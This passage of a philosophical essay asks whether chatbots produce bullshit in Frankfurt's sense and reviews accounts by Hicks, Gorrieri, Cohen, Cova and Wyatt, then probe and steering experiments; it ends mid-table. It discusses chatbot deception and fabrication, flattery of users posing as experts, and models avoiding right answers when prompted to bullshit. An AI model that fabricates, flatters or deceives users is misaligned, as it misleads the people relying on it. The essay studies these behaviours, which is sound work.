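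It also drops the blame that the word "bullshit" usually carries. Routledge argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter disregards truth in pursuit of some ulterior motive, and that the concept collapses without one. This is too strong, since Frankfurt says the essence of bullshit is indifference to how things really are, and an idle talker can be indifferent without wanting anything in particular. But Routledge is right that the word loses its moral force when there is nobody who should have cared. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz remark in *Chatbot apologies* that bullshit isn't a scientific concept and might not survive this much scrutiny. Philosophers can reasonably extend the word to machines, provided they don't assume that it still implies blame.

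The change also makes the charge harder to prove. If being unable to care about the truth were enough for soft bullshit, every mindless chatbot would produce it, however carefully it checked its answers. On Fisher's and DeVilling's accounts, proving the charge requires finding out how a particular system produces its answers or what its training rewarded, and the conclusion may differ from one chatbot to the next.

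## Hard bullshit: who misleads whom about what the chatbot is doing

A hard bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, and he also intends to mislead people about what he is doing. Hicks, Humphries and Slater give the example of an unprepared student, who may not mind whether anyone believes his remarks about the book, as long as they think he is seriously trying to get it right.

Of the bullshit charges against chatbots, hard bullshit seems the easiest to rebut, because a system without a mind can't intend to hide its lack of concern for truth. Frankfurt's stricter account, as Wyatt reads it, also requires an assertion, so if chatbots make no assertions, they meet neither requirement.

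Hicks, Humphries and Slater still think that ChatGPT intends to deceive its users in a "robust, although perhaps not literal, sense". They give two arguments, one based on ChatGPT's function and the other on the best way to predict what it will do.

### From function to intention

The argument from function runs roughly as follows:

1. ChatGPT's primary function is to imitate human speech.
2. It acquired this function in training, which works much as breeders do when they select animals for a trait.
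3. Functions that arise from selection are directed at something, as intentions are.
4. We can therefore treat ChatGPT's function as an intention to present itself as a normal conversational partner, with beliefs and intentions.
5. ChatGPT is not such a partner, so it intends to deceive users about its enterprise.

The third step draws on the work of philosophers who explain the mind in biological terms. A heart's function is to pump blood even when it fails to, and these philosophers hope to explain similarly how an intention can be aimed at something that never happens. But even if every intention depends on selection, selection also produces many things that aren't intentions. Many hoverflies have wasp-like stripes, which evolved because they mislead birds. The stripes' function is to mislead, but the fly doesn't intend to mislead. ChatGPT is far more flexible than a pattern of stripes,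 and it may have internal states that guide its output as an intention would. But the argument from function doesn't show that any of these states represents the goal of making users think they are talking to a person.

The conclusion also partly undermines itself. ChatGPT supposedly deceives users by making them think that something with intentions produced the text. If ChatGPT intends to give this impression, it has an intention, so the impression is partly correct. If it has no intentions, the impression is false, but ChatGPT didn't intend to create it.

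Hicks and his colleagues could reply that users are wrong about *which* intentions ChatGPT has. Users think it is trying to inform them, when it is only trying to sound like someone who is. This reply is closer to what Frankfurt meant, but Hicks and his colleagues would then have to show that training gives ChatGPT the function of seeming to care about truth, not just of sounding human.

### Routledge on motives and functions

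In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge tries to refute Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms, arguing that their critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims. Routledge's example of the actor rehearsing a script doesn't count against hard bullshit, because the actor isn't trying to mislead anyone about what she is doing.

Routledge's more relevant claim is that chatbots have no motives that threaten the truth. Routledge grants that chatbots have biases, some from cultural assumptions and some from their owners' politics, but replies that bias need not involve indifference to truth. That is right, since a biased person may care a great deal about the truth and still get it wrong. But if the argument from function works, ChatGPT does have something like a motive, so the disagreement depends on what its function is.

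Routledge distinguishes several theories of function, drawing on the philosopher Larry Wright and on Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who write about technical objects. According to Wright's 1973 theory, a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. For Houkes and Vermaas, an object's function depends on a plan for using it. Designers work out how people could use the object to achieve a goal and pass this plan on to users. The function is what the object must be able to do for the plan to succeed.

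Wright's theory gives only limited support to the argument for hard bullshit. In the first stage of training, a language model acquires its features because they improve its predictions of the next word, and nobody reads the output, so nobody is misled by it. In the second stage, human graders generally know that they are grading a program, so an answer can't get a high grade by convincing them that a person wrote it. But it could get one by sounding better informed than it is, as DeVilling thinks often happens. Selection could therefore give a chatbot the function of seeming reliable, though it could also give it the function of being reliable where engineers reward correct answers.

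On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, ChatGPT's function depends on what people plan to do with it. They use it to draft letters, look things up and practice languages, and none of these plans requires them to mislead anyone. A student who plans to pass off a generated essay as her own does need to mislead her teacher, but the intention to mislead is hers. Routledge's comparison of a language model to a compass fits this theory well. The needle's function is to show north because people navigate by it, but that gives us no reason to think the compass intends to help them, or to mislead them when it is wrong.

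Routledge also has a practical objection. Hicks told Times Higher Education that he hoped the word "bullshit" might dissuade students from using the technology. Routledge thinks this is unrealistic, citing a survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% a year earlier. Routledge would rather teach students to question the output, using narrower terms such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations. These are reasons not to use the word "bullshit" in a classroom, but they don't show that the charge is false.

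### Intentions that help us predict

Hicks, Humphries and Slater's other argument uses Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. People take this stance toward a chess program when they say it wants to protect its queen. They are tempted to take it toward ChatGPT too, because its methods emerged from training and nobody knows in detail how they work.

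If we suppose that ChatGPT wants to convey the truth, its falsehoods will surprise us. Hicks and his colleagues argue that we will anticipate its mistakes better if we instead ascribe to it the intentions of a hard bullshitter.

But we could predict the false citations equally well by supposing that ChatGPT produces whatever sounds plausible and has no wish to hide anything. To justify saying that it intends to mislead, we need behavior that this intention predicts better. A bluffing student usually keeps bluffing when his teacher presses him, and ChatGPT did much the same when it assured Schwartz that *Varghese* was a real case. However, the chatbot in DeVilling's example apologized for its answer about the time in Tokyo as soon as the user objected. ChatGPT also readily describes itself as a language model, which would be strange if it intended to pass for a person.

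*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why such behavior is hard to interpret. The intentional stance works because beliefs, desires and actions are connected, so knowing two often lets us predict the third. The paper finds the stance useful for language models but less reliable than it is for people or animals. A change of context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and a model may treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. The confident assurance and the apology may both be role-play, in which case neither reveals a lasting intention.

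According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to find language in apes, an agent deceives others only if it privately keeps an accurate representation of the facts it misleads them about. A hard bullshitter misleads people about what he is doing, so to be one, ChatGPT would not need to know whether *Varghese* existed, but it would need some representation of what it was really doing, such as producing plausible text, while presenting itself as doing something else. We can't establish this just by showing that the word "bullshitter" helps us predict its errors. For Dennett, roughly, a system has intentions if ascribing them predicts its behavior well enough. Anyone who thinks having an intention takes more than this can regard Hicks, Humphries and Slater's ascription as a convenient way of talking.

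### Intending to mislead without asserting

If ChatGPT can intend to deceive because it has a certain function, or because ascribing that intention helps us predict what it does, it is hard to see why it couldn't also intend to tell somebody something. Training that rewards correct answers might give it the function of informing people, and we can often predict what it will do by supposing that it means to answer our question. So anyone who ascribes intentions on these grounds can't also argue that chatbots assert nothing because they have no intentions. *Machine Bullshit* can't argue this either, because it treats AI systems as agents.

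They could still deny on other grounds that chatbots assert things. Butlin and Viebahn's argument about sanctions would be unaffected, because a system could intend to mislead people without having anything to lose when they found out. A follower of Grice could also point out that asserting requires a more complicated intention than deceiving. A plover can lead a fox away from its nest by dragging a wing as if it were broken. Perhaps the bird intends to make the fox believe that it is injured, but it doesn't intend the fox to recognize that intention. On Grice's account, a speaker who asserts something does intend the hearer to recognize the speaker's intention to produce a belief.

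A chatbot might similarly be able to deceive people without being able to assert anything. To produce hard bullshit, it would still have to say something, since Hicks, Humphries and Slater define all bullshit as a speaker's utterance. Hard bullshit is therefore compatible with the no-assertion view only if chatbots have some intentions and can say things, but lack something else that assertion requires.

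### The student and the bullshit machine

Hicks, Humphries and Slater also argue that even if ChatGPT has no intentions, people can use it to produce hard bullshit. For example, a student might hand in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. She doesn't care whether the essay is true, but she wants her teacher to think that an interested and attentive person wrote it. This is hard bullshit on any theory of the mind, because the intention to mislead is the student's. The person misled is her teacher, who may never have opened the program. In a study that Routledge cites, researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-generated coursework in a range of modules, and markers failed to detect 94% of it.

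People can also bullshit with a pen, but nobody calls a pen a bullshit machine. Hicks and his colleagues place ChatGPT somewhere between a pen, which writes nothing unless somebody guides it, and a human bullshitter, who acts on his own initiative. When students use a thesaurus to fill an essay with fancy words, they say, the essay is bullshit but the thesaurus isn't a bullshit artist. ChatGPT contributes more because it composes the sentences, so they think it might originate bullshit.

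They rely here on Frankfurt's claim that bullshit remains bullshit when somebody else repeats it, if its originator didn't care whether it was true. But this claim requires an original bullshitter, and if ChatGPT isn't a speaker, the student's essay doesn't have one. The essay becomes bullshit only when she hands it in without caring whether it is true, much as the note from the malfunctioning printing press becomes a forgery when somebody tries to spend it.

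A historian might ask ChatGPT to draft a paragraph, check each claim against the archives, correct two dates and publish the result. She cares about accuracy and has dealt with the risk of errors by checking, although Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that a student who cared about accuracy would not use a program infamous for making up sources. Flenady and Sparrow (2025), in *Cut the bullshit*, report a suggestion that students should likewise take responsibility for the accuracy of what AI contributes to their work.

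If ChatGPT originates bullshit and repeating it never changes this, the historian's paragraph is still bullshit after all her checking. That is hard to accept. It is more plausible that she isn't merely repeating the claims, because she now makes them on the strength of the evidence. (If she lets her editor think that she wrote the draft herself, she misleads him about its authorship, but not about whether she cares if it is true.)

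Blaming the user doesn't explain Schwartz's conversation with ChatGPT either, because he was the user and the false assurance about *Varghese* misled him. If anyone intended to mislead him, it must have been the people who designed or sold the program.

### The firm as bullshitter

Hicks, Humphries and Slater say that, whether or not ChatGPT has intentions, there is clearly an attempt to deceive "somewhere along the line", which justifies calling its output hard bullshit. On their view, the words and the intention to deceive can come from different sources.

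A person can bullshit by means of a machine that intends nothing. Suppose the owner of a fairground stall buys a machine that prints fortunes at random and hangs up a sign inviting visitors to consult the Professor. He hasn't read the fortunes and doesn't care whether they are true, but he wants visitors to think that someone wise is advising them. He is bullshitting, even though he didn't write the fortunes. To make the same charge against OpenAI, we would have to show that it doesn't care whether ChatGPT's answers are true and wants users to think it does.

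Gorrieri (2024), in *Is ChatGPT Full of Bullshit?*, develops a version of this charge. On her account, something is bullshit if it meets three requirements:

1. The bullshitter has no regard for whether the statement is true.
2. The bullshitter does not say so.
3. The bullshit serves an ulterior motive.

Gorrieri intends the second requirement to capture the deceptive side of bullshit and the third to capture its manipulative side. Nonsense verse openly disregards truth, so it isn't bullshit. Some philosophers hold that moral statements only express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Gorrieri's third requirement is meant to avoid counting such statements as bullshit when the speaker isn't manipulating anyone.

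To show that ChatGPT disregards truth, Gorrieri asked it about the biggest mushroom that ever existed. It described a 25-kilogram *Amanita muscaria* in Australia, and when she repeated the question, it described an 11-kilogram *Fistulina hepatica*. Gorrieri takes this as proof that training aims at plausible text. At least one answer must be wrong, but a system that aimed at the truth and was bad at reaching it might also contradict itself.

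For the second requirement, Gorrieri points out that ChatGPT gave her a stern warning when she asked about psychedelic mushrooms. It could have given a similar warning about its disregard for truth, but it didn't. This requirement is much weaker than Frankfurt's, because a system can fail to mention something without trying to hide it. Even a system without a mind could easily meet it. The omission may still mislead people who expect an answer to be true, but that doesn't show that anyone intended to mislead them.

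Gorrieri attributes the ulterior motive to OpenAI. Just as a copywriter may produce bullshit for a client's benefit, ChatGPT serves OpenAI's interest in keeping users in the chat. She thinks that remarks such as "Enjoy your flavorful Roasted Salmon!" sound like advertising slogans and make users feel that someone cares about them. But a copywriter knows what she is doing for her client, whereas ChatGPT may be more like the leaflet she writes. Moreover, the commercial motive supports the charge of bullshit only if OpenAI lets it replace a concern for accuracy. A company that publishes train timetables also wants customers to come back, and it serves that interest by getting the times right.

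There is some evidence that OpenAI cares about accuracy. In a 2025 statement that Wyatt quotes, OpenAI said it was working hard to make its systems more reliable, and argued that models invent things because standard training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A company might say this only to look responsible, but if OpenAI sincerely tries to reduce false answers, it isn't indifferent to truth as the stallholder is. It may still be reckless if it sells a product it knows will guess.

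OpenAI also warns its users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Gorrieri notes that in October 2024 this warning appeared at the bottom of each new chat, with advice to check important information. Gorrieri thinks it is there more to protect the company from liability than to guide users. In the warning, OpenAI admits only that ChatGPT is fallible. A careful encyclopedia could print the same warning, and its readers would still assume that the editors had tried to get the facts right.

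A company could display a franker notice, stating that the program produces likely text and that nothing checks whether the text is true. If the notice were prominent and accurate, it would be hard to accuse the company of hiding the program's indifference to truth. The answers might be just as unreliable as before, but they would no longer be the company's hard bullshit. The notice would do less good if the company also trained the program to assure doubtful users that its inventions were real. We would then have to decide whether the company meant users to believe the notice or the assurances.

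In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater warn that attributing agency to chatbots may shift blame away from users and programmers. Their warning is a good reason to look for the intention to deceive among people, and to be wary of their own suggestion that ChatGPT itself intends to deceive. A user who accepts that suggestion may blame the program for a decision that someone at the company made.

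### Users who know it is a machine

Most people who open ChatGPT know that it is a computer program, but they may still be wrong about what it is doing. Schwartz, for example, thought it was a search engine. People trust many machines, including calculators, because they think engineers designed them to give correct answers. Someone who believes this of a chatbot that merely produces likely text is badly mistaken about what it is doing.

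A user who understands how such a chatbot works expects plausible text and checks what matters, so its confident tone doesn't mislead her about what it is doing. But hard bullshit requires only an intention to mislead, so the unprepared student is still bullshitting if his teacher sees through him. Likewise, a company that hoped to fool its users isn't excused if they were too well informed to be fooled. However, the more users the company knows to be well informed, the less likely it is to have meant to fool them.

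Some users may know what the chatbot is doing and still respond to it as a person. Gorrieri suggests that human-like features encourage people to add a "fictional overlay" to the machine, and notes that some have used ChatGPT as a therapist or fallen in love with AI products. On Mallory's fictionalism, such responses need not involve a false belief. Hicks, Humphries and Slater allow in Scientific American that the idea of ChatGPT having a conversation with us might be "a bit of a pretense".

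If users knowingly join in this pretense, the claim that ChatGPT deceives them by imitating a person is mistaken. The imitation is more like an actor's costume, which helps the audience imagine a king without making them believe the actor is one.

Fictionalism doesn't rule out every kind of deception, because people also use the pretense to learn about the real world. To borrow Mallory's examples, a company that sold Ouija boards as calculators would mislead its customers even if none of them believed a spirit was inside.

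## Bullshit as a fault in the text

On an output-based account, bullshit is a fault in what a speaker or machine produces, regardless of what state of mind, if any, led to it. A text can therefore be bullshit without a bullshitter behind it. G. A. Cohen proposed this approach in 2002, though he was thinking of French philosophers rather than machines.

### Cohen's unclarifiable texts

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen starts from two senses of the noun "bullshit" in the Oxford English Dictionary: "nonsense, rubbish", and trivial or insincere talk. Frankfurt's bullshit is the insincere talk of everyday life, while Cohen is interested in nonsense in academic writing, which an honest author can produce.

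The nonsense that interests him most is *unclarifiable*. It is obscure, and nobody can make it clear, because any clear version is no longer recognizable as what the author said. He borrows a test for this from Arthur Brown, another professor. Add a "not" to the sentence, or take one out. If it seems just as plausible as before, you haven't grasped anything in it. One of his specimens is a sentence by the Marxist philosopher Étienne Balibar about dialectic and class struggle. Cohen remarks that it can sound pretty good if you read it quickly, and that the remedy is to read it more slowly. He adds that he knows Balibar to be an honest thinker. (Good poetry may be unclarifiable too, so he exempts texts that are valuable for what they suggest to a reader.)

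Cohen also has a practical reason for looking at the text. He thinks we should "criticize the product, which is visible, and not the process". A critic can show that a page makes no sense without accusing its author of anything, and such accusations are often false.

Cohen had said that Frankfurt's kind of bullshit was only one of many, and Frankfurt replied that he didn't doubt it. Reitsma (2025), in *Bullshitting as Deceptive Insinuation*, also reads him as accepting that Cohen's kind exists alongside his own. His objections were to the details. According to Prospect's *It's all bullshit* (2025), he complained that Cohen refuses to define "clear" and doesn't say how much unclarity makes a text bullshit. He also pointed out that a text may seem absurd because it is original, and that scholars may make sense of it later. This last objection is the most serious, because anyone who calls a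 text unclarifiable is predicting that no future reader will be able to clarify it.

If both kinds deserve the name, the no-assertion view is a problem for only one of them, so a chatbot that can't bullshit might still produce bullshit. One of Cohen's senses of "bullshitter" could even fit a machine. He says the word may mean someone disposed to produce bullshit, for whatever reason, and compares this to a weed-killer, which kills without intending to.

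However, most chatbot falsehoods aren't obscure. The statement that *Varghese* is a real case is clear, and adding "not" makes it true. Judge Castel called the legal analysis in the invented opinion gibberish, so parts of the opinion might qualify as bullshit in this sense, but the citation wouldn't.

Maes and Schaubroeck, in *Different Kinds and Aspects of Bullshit*, raise a similar problem about pseudoscience. An astrologer who predicts an earthquake on a particular date may sincerely believe it, so Frankfurt's account doesn't cover the prediction. The prediction is also too specific to be unclarifiable. Maes and Schaubroeck develop a passing remark of Cohen's that a text can also be bullshit because its arguments are grossly illogical or ignore the evidence. This comes closer to describing what is wrong with an invented legal case, but it makes the notion of bullshit much broader.

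### Condemning the good answers with the bad

David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan applied the output-based approach to chatbots in 2025. As Wyatt reports, they agree with Hicks, Humphries and Slater that chatbots sometimes produce bullshit, but they would identify it by flaws such as "falsity, exaggeration, illogicality, damning shallowness, and pseudo-profundity". A model tuned for correctness will still sometimes produce text with these flaws. We can identify these flaws without deciding whether the model cares, or could care, about truth.

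Gunkel and Coghlan also complain that under Hicks, Humphries and Slater's process-based account, every answer a chatbot gives is bullshit, including the good ones. The three philosophers accept this consequence, writing in Scientific American that ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it says true things".

Cova makes a parallel argument about people. John trusts television documentaries and repeats what he hears in them. After one documentary he says that homeopathy can cure cancer, and after another that it doesn't work. He was equally careless both times, but only the first remark seems to be bullshit. One could reply that the documentary is part of the process that produced each remark, and that the makers of the second may have checked their facts. That reply doesn't apply to two answers that the same chatbot produced in the same way.

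But the complaint partly assumes its conclusion. Frankfurt held that a counterfeit can be perfect and still be a counterfeit, and anyone who agrees will expect some true answers to be bullshit. Wyatt also concedes that a subtler process-based account might separate good answers from bad. Fisher's account only partly does so, because under it every factual answer from a chatbot that checks nothing still counts as bullshit. That is little help to a user deciding which of two answers from such a chatbot to reject.

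### Sardines in oil

Cova describes a cartoon by the French artist Gotlib in which a diner orders "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and the waiter brings sardines in oil.

The name is bullshit, but whoever wrote the menu wasn't indifferent to the truth. The name has some connection with the dish, and experienced diners could guess roughly what they would get. Cova concludes that what makes it bullshit is the gap between how it sounds and what it amounts to. On his definition, a claim is bullshit if:

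1. someone presents it as an interesting contribution to an inquiry, or it looks like one at first sight;
2. a minimally competent inquirer who inspected it more closely would find it much less interesting.

A contribution is interesting if it answers a question that matters to us in a surprising or illuminating way. A minimally competent inquirer understands the terms, can spot obviously bad reasoning and knows what most people around her know. She asks what the claim means, then checks whatever is easy to look up. She may find that the claim is meaningless, obviously false, trivial, impossible to support with evidence, or irrelevant.

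The standard of inspection is modest so that errors that are hard to find don't count as bullshit. If a scientist proposes a bold hypothesis and a colleague takes years to disprove it, the scientist wasn't talking bullshit. Similarly, the claim that the Earth is at the center of the solar system is bullshit in Europe today but wasn't in the fifteenth century, when an ordinary inquirer couldn't have found the mistake.

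Cova thinks his account works better for machines than most process-based accounts do. Psychologists who study "pseudo-profound bullshit" take their sentences from programs such as the New Age Bullshit Generator, which string impressive words together at random. The programs have no attitude to truth, so those accounts make it hard to explain why the sentences are bullshit.

A defender of a process-based account might reply that people call such sentences bullshit because they assume that somebody wrote them without caring about the truth. Cova thinks that we instead first notice that a claim is empty, and then charitably infer that its author didn't care about the truth, since otherwise he would have to be rather stupid. The psychologists know where their sentences came from and still call them bullshit, which favors Cova.

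*Varghese* fits his definition well. It seemed to settle the time-limit question Schwartz needed to answer, and a competent lawyer could have discovered with a routine search that the case didn't exist.

Duller inventions fit this account less well. Cova says that a cheating husband who claims to have had lunch with Bob from accounting is lying but not bullshitting, because the lie doesn't purport to be interesting. Many chatbot errors are just as dull, such as a wrong page number or a wrong middle initial for an author. Nobody expects such details to be illuminating, so hardly anybody will check them.

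### A reading list and a referee report

Wyatt keeps the idea that bullshit is hot air but drops most of the theory built around it. On his definition, an assertion that someone offers as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if and only if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.

He applies this to two cases. In the first, he asks ChatGPT for five articles on deflationary theories of truth from the last ten years. ChatGPT produces a convincing list, but a Google search shows that none of the articles exists. The list doesn't help him find articles, so on his account it is bullshit. In the second case, he gives Anthropic's chatbot Claude a draft of his own paper and asks for the report of a hard-headed referee at the philosophy journal *Mind*. The report identifies serious flaws he had missed, and he improves the paper. This furthers his aim, so the report isn't bullshit. On Hicks, Humphries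 and Slater's account, both outputs are bullshit.

These verdicts seem right, but both cases are extreme. If one of the five articles had been real, the list would have furthered the aim of finding articles, so as a whole it wouldn't have been bullshit, even though ChatGPT had invented the other four. We could avoid this result by judging each item separately. We could then say that a referee report contains three good objections and one piece of bullshit, which is a sensible way to describe many referee reports.

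The word "any" also causes a problem in the menu example. In Wyatt's retelling, Shane, a New Zealander in a restaurant in Nice, points at random to a dish on the menu and asks the waiter what it is. Wyatt says the waiter's pompous answer furthers none of Shane's aims. But it tells him the dish comes from the sea, which would be useful if he were allergic to fish. Cova's definition handles this case better, because it allows that a claim can be bullshit even if it delivers something, as long as it delivers much less than it seemed to promise.

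Wyatt also defines bullshitting without mentioning attitudes. Something is bullshitting when it carries out a process that produces bullshit more often than not, such as speculating about a subject it knows little about. This definition is hard to apply because the result depends on how we describe the process. If ChatGPT was answering questions when it invented *Varghese*, it was doing something it usually does fairly well, so it wasn't bullshitting. If it was supplying precedents on a narrow point of law without access to a legal database, it may well have been.

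Wyatt holds that whether a chatbot is a bullshitter depends on the context. He imagines a model that engineers trained only on medical articles and taught never to decline a question. A user asks it when Sally Hemings, whom Thomas Jefferson enslaved, was born. The model is disposed to produce bullshit in this context, while a model that had learned a lot about early American history would not be. This view is sensible, and it gives users some idea of when to be careful. But a user often can't tell which context she is in, because she doesn't know what data the model learned from.

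### Taking out the assertion

Wyatt rejects Cova's separate account of bullshit*ting* for machines, partly because it implies that language models can perform communicative acts, which is highly contentious. But Wyatt himself defines bullshit as a kind of assertion, and asserting is a communicative act. If chatbots assert nothing, the list of invented articles can't be bullshit by his definition, even if it is useless.

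Cova's definition uses the word "claim", which Wyatt changes to "assertion" when he restates it. If claiming is asserting, Cova's definition excludes chatbot text as well. However, Cova applies it to sentences that programs put together at random, so by "claim" he presumably means something looser, such as a sentence that at least appears to describe how things are.

We can make the looser reading explicit by replacing "assertion" with "text that people take as a contribution". "Offers" has to go as well, since an offer needs somebody to make it. Wyatt's definition then becomes:

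*A text is bullshit, relative to an inquiry, if people would naturally take it as a contribution to that inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims.*

This account needs no speaker. Even a fictionalist can accept it, by saying that users take the text as a contribution within the make-believe. It makes ChatGPT's list of articles bullshit again, but unfortunately it also makes several other things bullshit.

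Suppose the tide leaves stones on a beach that spell "PATH" beside a gap in the dunes, and a lost walker follows the gap to a dead end. Anyone would take the stones for directions, and they are no help, so by the new definition they are bullshit. That is absurd, given how they got there. We could require that somebody designed the source to produce text for people to read, which would exclude the stones but not chatbots or the New Age Bullshit Generator. This requirement concerns how the text came about, so the account would no longer be purely output-based, though it still wouldn't require anyone to be indifferent to truth.

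A broken calculator meets the new requirement. If a user multiplies 7 by 8 and the calculator displays 54, she takes the number as an answer, but it furthers none of her aims. We would say the calculator is wrong or broken, but we would hardly call the number bullshit.

The calculator shows its mistake as a bare number, whereas ChatGPT gave the *Varghese* opinion a docket number, the names of real judges and quotations from other decisions. Such details normally indicate that somebody has looked something up. So we might borrow from Cova again and say that a text is bullshit only if its wording makes it seem much better supported or more informative than an easy check would show it to be. This condition excludes the calculator but still covers *Varghese*, along with many of the dull inventions that Cova's own definition seems to miss, since an exact page number suggests that somebody has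 seen the page, even if nobody finds it interesting.

### The honest mistake

The revised definition still fails on honest mistakes. Suppose a historian copies a reference from a library catalogue into a footnote, complete with volume, page and date. The catalogue is wrong and the document doesn't exist, as another search would show. A rival who has looked at nothing makes up the same footnote, word for word. The rival's footnote is bullshit and the historian's is a mistake, but the text is identical, so nothing in it can explain the difference.

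A defender of the output-based account can reply that both footnotes are bullshit and only the rival was bullshitting. Cohen would say something like this about nonsense, and the reply is convincing there, because a sincere author doesn't make a meaningless page any better. It is less convincing for a clear but false sentence. Cohen's main notion didn't apply to such sentences, but Gunkel and Coghlan list falsity among the faults of bullshit, and Wyatt lists inaccuracy, along with vagueness and ambiguity. Wyatt says only that these features make an assertion more likely to be bullshit. But if your neighbor is wrong about the last bus, her answer furthers none of your aims, so it is bullshit by his definition. Cova could probably deny that it is, but only because bus times are uninteresting.

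We already have words for answers that are false or useless. Routledge wants memorable concepts for specific problems with AI output instead of blanket moral judgments. A concept of bullshit that covers everything from vagueness to fabrication avoids moral judgment but isn't specific.

Under Wyatt's definition, "bullshit" also no longer picks out what worried Frankfurt. As Fisher puts it, bullshitters undermine "the normative status of truth itself" because they treat truth as irrelevant. The historian's mistake doesn't do this, and she will correct it if someone points it out. If the Fourth of July orator happens to get his history right and tells the crowd something useful, his speech isn't bullshit by this definition, even though he still doesn't care about the truth.

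Cova argues that his version explains the danger of bullshit better than Frankfurt's does. Bullshit is pleasant as long as we don't look at it closely, so it gives us a reason not to look and to resent people who do. His example is the academic reference letter. Most professors who write inflated letters care about truth and despise bullshit, but the most impressive letters tend to win, so they have to exaggerate to give their students a chance. On this view, bullshit can spread and weaken people's interest in the truth even if nobody was indifferent to it at first.

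This argument applies to chatbots without assuming that they have minds. An answer full of case names and quotations gives a busy lawyer what he hoped for, and so a reason to stop searching. But the argument depends on the answer being attractive, which Wyatt's definition doesn't require. It doesn't apply to a calculator that displays 54, for example, because that doesn't discourage anybody from doing arithmetic.

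Cohen's advice to criticize the visible product also works less well for chatbots than it did for French philosophy. Readers can find the fault in Balibar's sentence by reading it slowly. Wyatt could judge Claude's report similarly, by comparing each objection with his draft. But he couldn't have seen that the articles ChatGPT listed didn't exist, however slowly he read the list, because an invented reference can look exactly like a real one. He had to search for the articles, and a user who knows nothing about how chatbots produce references may see no reason to.

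## Evidence on whether today's chatbots are indifferent to truth

On Fisher's and DeVilling's accounts, whether a chatbot bullshits depends on how it works or how engineers trained it, and researchers can investigate both. They can look for internal states that track whether a sentence is true and test whether the chatbot's answers depend on them. If the answers don't, the chatbot is indifferent to truth in the thin sense, but if they do, it is hard to call the chatbot indifferent unless one insists that only a mind can care about truth.

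No such experiment can show that a chatbot asserts anything, because Butlin and Viebahn's thermometer also has a state that tracks the facts, yet it asserts nothing.

Arguments that chatbots are indifferent to truth have usually relied on a description of the technology. For example, Landes (2025) argues in *Learning from AI's Bullshit* that language models are bullshitting because they only predict likely next words. But "predicting the next word" describes a model's task and leaves open how the model does it. One good way to predict the next word in the answer key to a true-or-false quiz is to work out which statements are true. Whether models do anything like this is an empirical question.

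### Internal states that track truth

A model represents sentences as points in a space with many dimensions. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, compared the points for true and false statements. In large enough models, true statements lay toward one side and false ones toward the other, so a simple program called a probe could classify them by their coordinates. Researchers call the direction from the false statements to the true ones a truth direction.

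Later studies have found truth directions in many models, but have also found them less uniform than they first seemed. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, extracted these directions without labeling any statement as true, and tested the method on 14 models from six families. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the direction changes with the type of task and the wording of the instructions.

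*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes trained on five kinds of truth, including definitions, empirical facts and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others, but all of them failed on flattery. To study flattery, the researchers asked Meta's Llama 3.3 a science question, then asked it again while posing as an expert who favored a particular answer. On the cases in which the model switched to the expert's answer, the probes scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Switching isn't always insincere, since it can be sensible to defer to an expert. A probe trained on everything, including flattery, did well. The model therefore represents the difference between flattering and truthful answers, but not in the way it represents ordinary falsehoods.

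An internal state that tracks truth is only weak evidence against indifference if the model's answers don't depend on it. Ying and colleagues also altered the model's internal states. Shifting them along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model favor right answers over wrong ones more strongly, but shifting them along the general truth direction made it do slightly worse. The general direction may therefore have no useful effect on the answers.

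### Whether answers depend on these states

Experiments on when models decline to answer give better evidence of dependence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) first measured how confident models were when they had to answer, then gave them the option of declining. Low confidence predicted declining about ten times as strongly as the other explanations tested. Raising the models' internal signal for confidence made them decline less often, and lowering it made them decline more often.

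If a model's confidence tends to be higher when its answer is right, and the model withholds answers when its confidence is low, then it has at least a rough version of the assessment that Fisher says bullshitting lacks, even though confidence isn't the same as truth.

An experiment on deliberate bullshitting gives weaker support. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026), Morales, Dominik and colleagues told three models to answer 210 four-option multiple-choice questions as a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter. A bullshitter doesn't need to work out the right answer, so the researchers expected this role to take the least reasoning. Instead, all three models produced more reasoning as bullshitters than as truth-tellers, and Qwen produced about four times as much.

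The bullshitters didn't answer at random either. Random answers would have been right 25% of the time, but GPT-OSS was right 76% of the time, Qwen 41% and Gemma 12%. To do so much worse than chance, Gemma must often have identified the right answer and avoided it, as a liar would.

Ignoring the truth on purpose took these models extra work, which would be odd if they normally ignored it. However, the extra work may simply reflect confusion about the role. Qwen's written reasoning included the question of whether a bullshitter would answer correctly, and sometimes the suspicion that the instruction was a test.

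### The Bullshit Index

*Machine Bullshit*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, measures how closely a model's claims follow its beliefs. To estimate a belief, the researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability it assigns to the statement's being true. To identify a claim, they have another language model read the chatbot's reply to a user and classify what it says. The Bullshit Index is then:

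BI = 1 − |r|

r = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ σ × √(q(1 − q))

M₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and M₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. The standard deviation of its beliefs is σ, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose that three chatbots have the same beliefs about four statements but make different claims:

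| Statement | Belief that it is true | Sincere chatbot | Lying chatbot | Indifferent chatbot |
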